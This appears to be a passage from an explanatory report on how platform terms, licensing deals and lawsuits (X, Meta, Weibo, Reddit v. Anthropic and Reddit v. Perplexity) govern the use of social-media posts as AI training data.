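X has the most explicit terms. Since November 2024, they have allowed the company to train AI models on users' posts, and users who object have to change a setting. In principle, Grok's developers can therefore use most of X's 17T tokens, excluding posts from private accounts and from users who opted out.

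SpaceX tells investors in its prospectus that access to X helps Grok by "grounding outputs in up-to-date knowledge and diverse viewpoints", which seems to refer to live lookups more than training.

X's terms allow it to train AI on users' posts, but European regulators have challenged the practice. In August 2024 the Irish Data Protection Commission, which supervises X for the European Union, took the company to court for training Grok on Europeans' public posts. X agreed to stop using posts it had processed for this purpose between 7 May and 1 August 2024. In April 2025 the regulator opened a formal inquiry into whether the training was lawful.

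Meta trains on public posts and comments by adults on Facebook and Instagram. It says it doesn't use private messages between friends or posts shared only with friends. In September 2024 a Meta executive confirmed to an Australian Senate inquiry that the company had used public posts going back to 2007, which covers nearly all of Facebook's history.

In Europe, Meta postponed its plans in 2024 at the Irish regulator's request and started training on 27 May 2025, after giving users a form to object. A German consumer association had asked the Higher Regional Court of Cologne to stop the training. EU privacy law lets a company process personal data without consent if it has a "legitimate interest" that people's own rights do not outweigh. The court decided on 23 May that training AI was such an interest and that Meta could not achieve it just as well by less intrusive means. It counted in Meta's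 favor that the posts were already public and that users could object or make them private. The proceedings were urgent, so the court's examination of the facts was limited, and its decision doesn't bind courts in other countries. A second German court rejected a similar request in August 2025 because it saw no urgency, and did not decide whether the training was legal.

How much text this makes available depends on how much of Facebook is public, and Meta doesn't publish that figure. It can't be worked out from the 2 trillion posts that were searchable in 2015, because Facebook's search also finds posts that only a user's friends may see. Since 2014 the default audience for a new user's posts has been friends, which has probably reduced the public share. If a quarter of the text were public, the public part of a 50T to 200T stock would be between 12T and 50T. That is about the size of the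 largest disclosed training sets, but even Meta couldn't use all of Educating Silicon's 140T unless it began training on posts that people had restricted to friends.

Weibo's terms mainly restrict outsiders. Its 2017 user agreement bars users from letting anyone else scrape Weibo's content without the company's written permission. In 2016 the Beijing Intellectual Property Court ruled for Weibo against Maimai, a professional networking app that had taken data about Weibo's users, and held that an outsider needs consent from both the platform and the users. Weibo itself is in a better position, but China's 2023 rules on generative AI still require a developer to have a legal basis, such as consent, for training on personal information. A general agreement to let Weibo display and distribute posts may not be enough.

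### What Reddit charges

Reddit is the only platform whose text has something like a public price. It signed $203 million of contracts in January 2024, with terms of two to three years according to its prospectus. News reports put Google's share at about $60 million a year. OpenAI signed a separate agreement in May 2024 at an undisclosed price. The Straits Times' *Reddit stock rout on lack of AI deals* (2026) describes the Google and OpenAI deals as worth hundreds of millions of dollars.

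Dividing Google's annual fee by Reddit's estimated 0.6T tokens gives $100 per million tokens a year. Other denominators give much higher prices:

| What the $60 million is assumed to buy | Tokens | Price per million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Everything on Reddit | 600 billion | $100 |
| Only the filtered Reddit text in Dolma | 76 billion | $790 |
| Only one year's new posts | 75 billion | $800 |

Even the lowest of these probably overstates what Google would pay for training text alone. A developer needs to copy an old post only once, so an annual fee must be partly for new posts. Fortune (2024) also reports that the agreements with Google and OpenAI allow Reddit results to appear in Google searches and ChatGPT's answers, a use separate from training. A licence also protects the buyer from lawsuits. At $100 per million tokens, a training set of 33T tokens would cost $3.3 billion a year, and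 a developer is unlikely to pay that much for ordinary web text.

Reddit doesn't report its licensing revenue separately but includes it in "other revenue", so licensing can't bring in more than that category's total. Reddit's total revenue was $895 million in the third quarter of 2026, according to its letter to shareholders, as cited in EconoTimes' *Reddit Revenue Rises 53% as Search Referrals Fall Further* (2026). Advertising brought in $847 million of this, according to Rijo's *Reddit ad revenue gains 54% to $847m as daily users stall* (2026). That leaves $48 million in other revenue, up from $36 million a year earlier (Reddit, 2025). Licensing therefore brings in at most about 5% of Reddit's revenue. Google's fee of $15 million a quarter is less than 2%.

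### The dispute with Google

According to reports in July 2026, Reddit might let the Google contract lapse. 中财网's *Reddit与谷歌AI协议谈判遇阻 股价重挫近6%* (2026), a short item on a Chinese financial news site, described the renewal talks as deadlocked. The contract lets Google train its models on Reddit posts. But Google also shows AI-written answers at the top of its search results, and people who read those have less reason to visit Reddit, where they would see advertisements. A week later, Reddit's chief executive, Steve Huffman, complained that "people don't want a summary of reddit, they want reddit" (quoted in Bell, 2026, *Reddit's CEO sure seems frustrated with Google's AI overviews*).

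Reddit then published its quarterly results without announcing any new licence, and its shares fell 21% in a day. Huffman told investors that data licensing was "an expanding marketplace" beyond Google and OpenAI but wouldn't comment on any negotiations. According to The Straits Times, Reddit's executives want a higher fee, and they also want chatbots that use its posts to name Reddit and send readers to the site.

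The revenue figures make that demand easy to understand. In October, visits from search engines were falling by more than a million a week on average. Huffman warned that the number of daily users, about 130 million, could drop by a low double-digit percentage in the fourth quarter, according to Reuters' *Reddit Puts Logged in Experience First As Google AI Hits Traffic* (2026). If 10% fewer users meant 10% less advertising revenue, Reddit would lose $85 million a quarter, more than five times what Google pays. The loss would be smaller if people who arrive from a search see fewer advertisements than regular users. Google has a reason to renew if a competitor would otherwise get the posts and Google wouldn't.

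Neither company appears to have announced a renewal or termination since. Reddit is keeping its existing data agreements while it shuts down free access, according to MediaPost's *Reddit Ending Data-Scraping, Will Keep Existing Agreements* (2026).

### Closing the free routes

Until now, an outsider could read most of Reddit without an account. The company planned to end its RSS feeds, which list new posts in a format programs can read, in November 2026. Its old public API, which programs use to request posts in bulk, is due to follow in March 2027. Reddit also intends to require a login for most content, though Fischer (2026) notes in *Reddit moves to logged-in experience as AI eats search* that the homepage will stay open. Bell (2026) reports in *Reddit will force users to log in* that the first tests are outside the United States. Limiting scraping is only part of the motive, as Vargas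 (2026) also mentions better-targeted advertising and keeping users engaged in *Reddit Is Going Login Only. Blame Google*.

The login requirement would turn Reddit into a closed platform, but it comes too late to protect much of the existing text. Common Crawl and open collections such as Dolma already contain years of Reddit posts, though Reddit can still protect new ones.

X restricted access earlier. In 2023 it began requiring a login for most browsing and charged $5,000 a month for up to a million posts through its API. At 16 tokens per post, that is about $310 per million tokens, three times the price implied by Google's contract with Reddit. At a million posts a month, a customer would need 75,000 years to download the 900 billion public tweets that Pfeffer and colleagues estimated. Since June 2025, X's developer terms have also prohibited API customers from using posts to train large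 general-purpose models.

A login wall makes it much easier for a platform to claim breach of contract over scraping, because anyone who creates an account must first accept the platform's terms. In January 2024 a federal judge in California ruled against Meta in a suit over scraping by Bright Data, a company that sells web data. The judge found that Meta's terms did not forbid collecting public pages while logged out.

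### Reddit v. Anthropic

Reddit is trying to prove such a breach by Anthropic, which develops the Claude chatbot. It sued in a California state court in 2025, alleging that Anthropic's bots had scraped posts to train Claude. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic loses bid to keep Reddit's 5 scraping claims in federal court*, lists the claims: breach of contract, unjust enrichment, trespass to chattels (here, interfering with Reddit's servers), interference with Reddit's contracts with its users, and unfair competition. None is a copyright claim, and Reddit would have trouble bringing one because its users own the copyright in their posts.

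Anthropic moved the case to federal court, arguing that the state claims were really about copying and so were overridden by federal copyright law. The Copyright Act overrides a state claim if the material is of a kind that copyright covers and the right asserted is equivalent to a copyright owner's. Judge Trina Thompson found that Reddit's content probably met the first condition, but that the claims did not meet the second because each had an "extra element" beyond copying, such as a breach of limits on how and why visitors may use the site, a burden on its servers, or a false statement by Anthropic. In an order signed on 28 March 2026, she sent all five claims back to state court.

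Fair use, a rule in American copyright law, permits some copying without the owner's permission. It has helped AI companies defend themselves against authors whose books they trained on, but it doesn't excuse a company for breaking a promise not to copy. If Reddit proves that Anthropic accepted its user agreement and then broke it, Anthropic could lose even if a court would have considered the training fair use.

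Reddit hasn't proved that yet. Thompson was deciding only where the case belongs when she wrote that the two companies "are contractually bound by Reddit's User Agreement", and she relied on allegations that Anthropic had not yet had to answer. At the hearing, Anthropic's lawyer agreed that the user agreement lets bots visit the site but not scrape it, though the lawyer called the contract itself "an allegation of a bargain".

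Other judges may also rule differently. In May 2024 a judge in the same federal district dismissed a suit by X against Bright Data, holding that copyright law overrode X's claims over the copying and sale of public posts. He reasoned that X could otherwise control the copying of text that belonged to its users. Anthropic could make a similar argument in the state court.

The amount of text in dispute may be small. Reddit alleges that Anthropic's bots visited its site about 100,000 times. If each visit collected a page of 5,000 tokens, the total would be 0.5 billion tokens, less than a thousandth of Reddit's stock. The case matters more for the precedent it could set, since nearly every large website has terms of use.

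### Reddit v. SerpApi and Perplexity

In October 2025 Reddit sued Perplexity, an AI search company, and three data companies, including SerpApi, in New York. It accuses the data companies of taking Reddit posts from Google's search results. Reddit alleges that they disguised their programs as ordinary users and opened almost three billion results pages containing its content in two weeks of July 2025. The suit relies on a section of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act that prohibits bypassing technical measures that control access to copyrighted works.

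Techdirt's *Reddit’s ‘AI Scraping’ Lawsuit Is An Attack On The Open Internet* (2025) makes the critics' case that the barriers belonged to Google, which isn't a party to the suit, and that the posts belong to Reddit's users. It adds that Perplexity answers questions with links to its sources, much as a search engine does. The article argues that if collecting public search results this way is illegal, search engines and archives are at risk too, and that a win for Reddit "would fundamentally close off most of the open internet". It accepts that scrapers can burden websites but says abuse should usually be dealt with by technical means.

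On 31 July 2026 a federal court in Manhattan largely refused to dismiss Reddit's scraping case, according to Law360's *Reddit AI Data Scraping Case Mostly Survives Dismissal*. MediaPost's *Reddit Can Proceed With Scraping Claims Against Perplexity, SerpApi* (2026) reports that the claims against both companies continue. At this stage a judge decides only whether the alleged conduct would break the law if it happened, so the defendants can raise many of the same objections later. Neither this case nor the one against Anthropic appears to have produced a ruling on the merits.

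Law360 says the posts were meant to train Perplexity's models, but Techdirt points out that Perplexity's own models were modified versions of other companies' open models. If Perplexity wanted the posts mainly to answer questions, the case concerns live search more than training data, though a ruling for Reddit would restrict both.

The critics' argument is stronger against the SerpApi suit than it would be against the Anthropic suit. Anthropic's bots allegedly visited Reddit's own servers, where Reddit has an obvious interest in setting rules, while SerpApi collected what Google had already published. But a win over Anthropic could also hurt academics and small developers, who have relied on free access to Reddit and few of whom could afford a licence like Google's.
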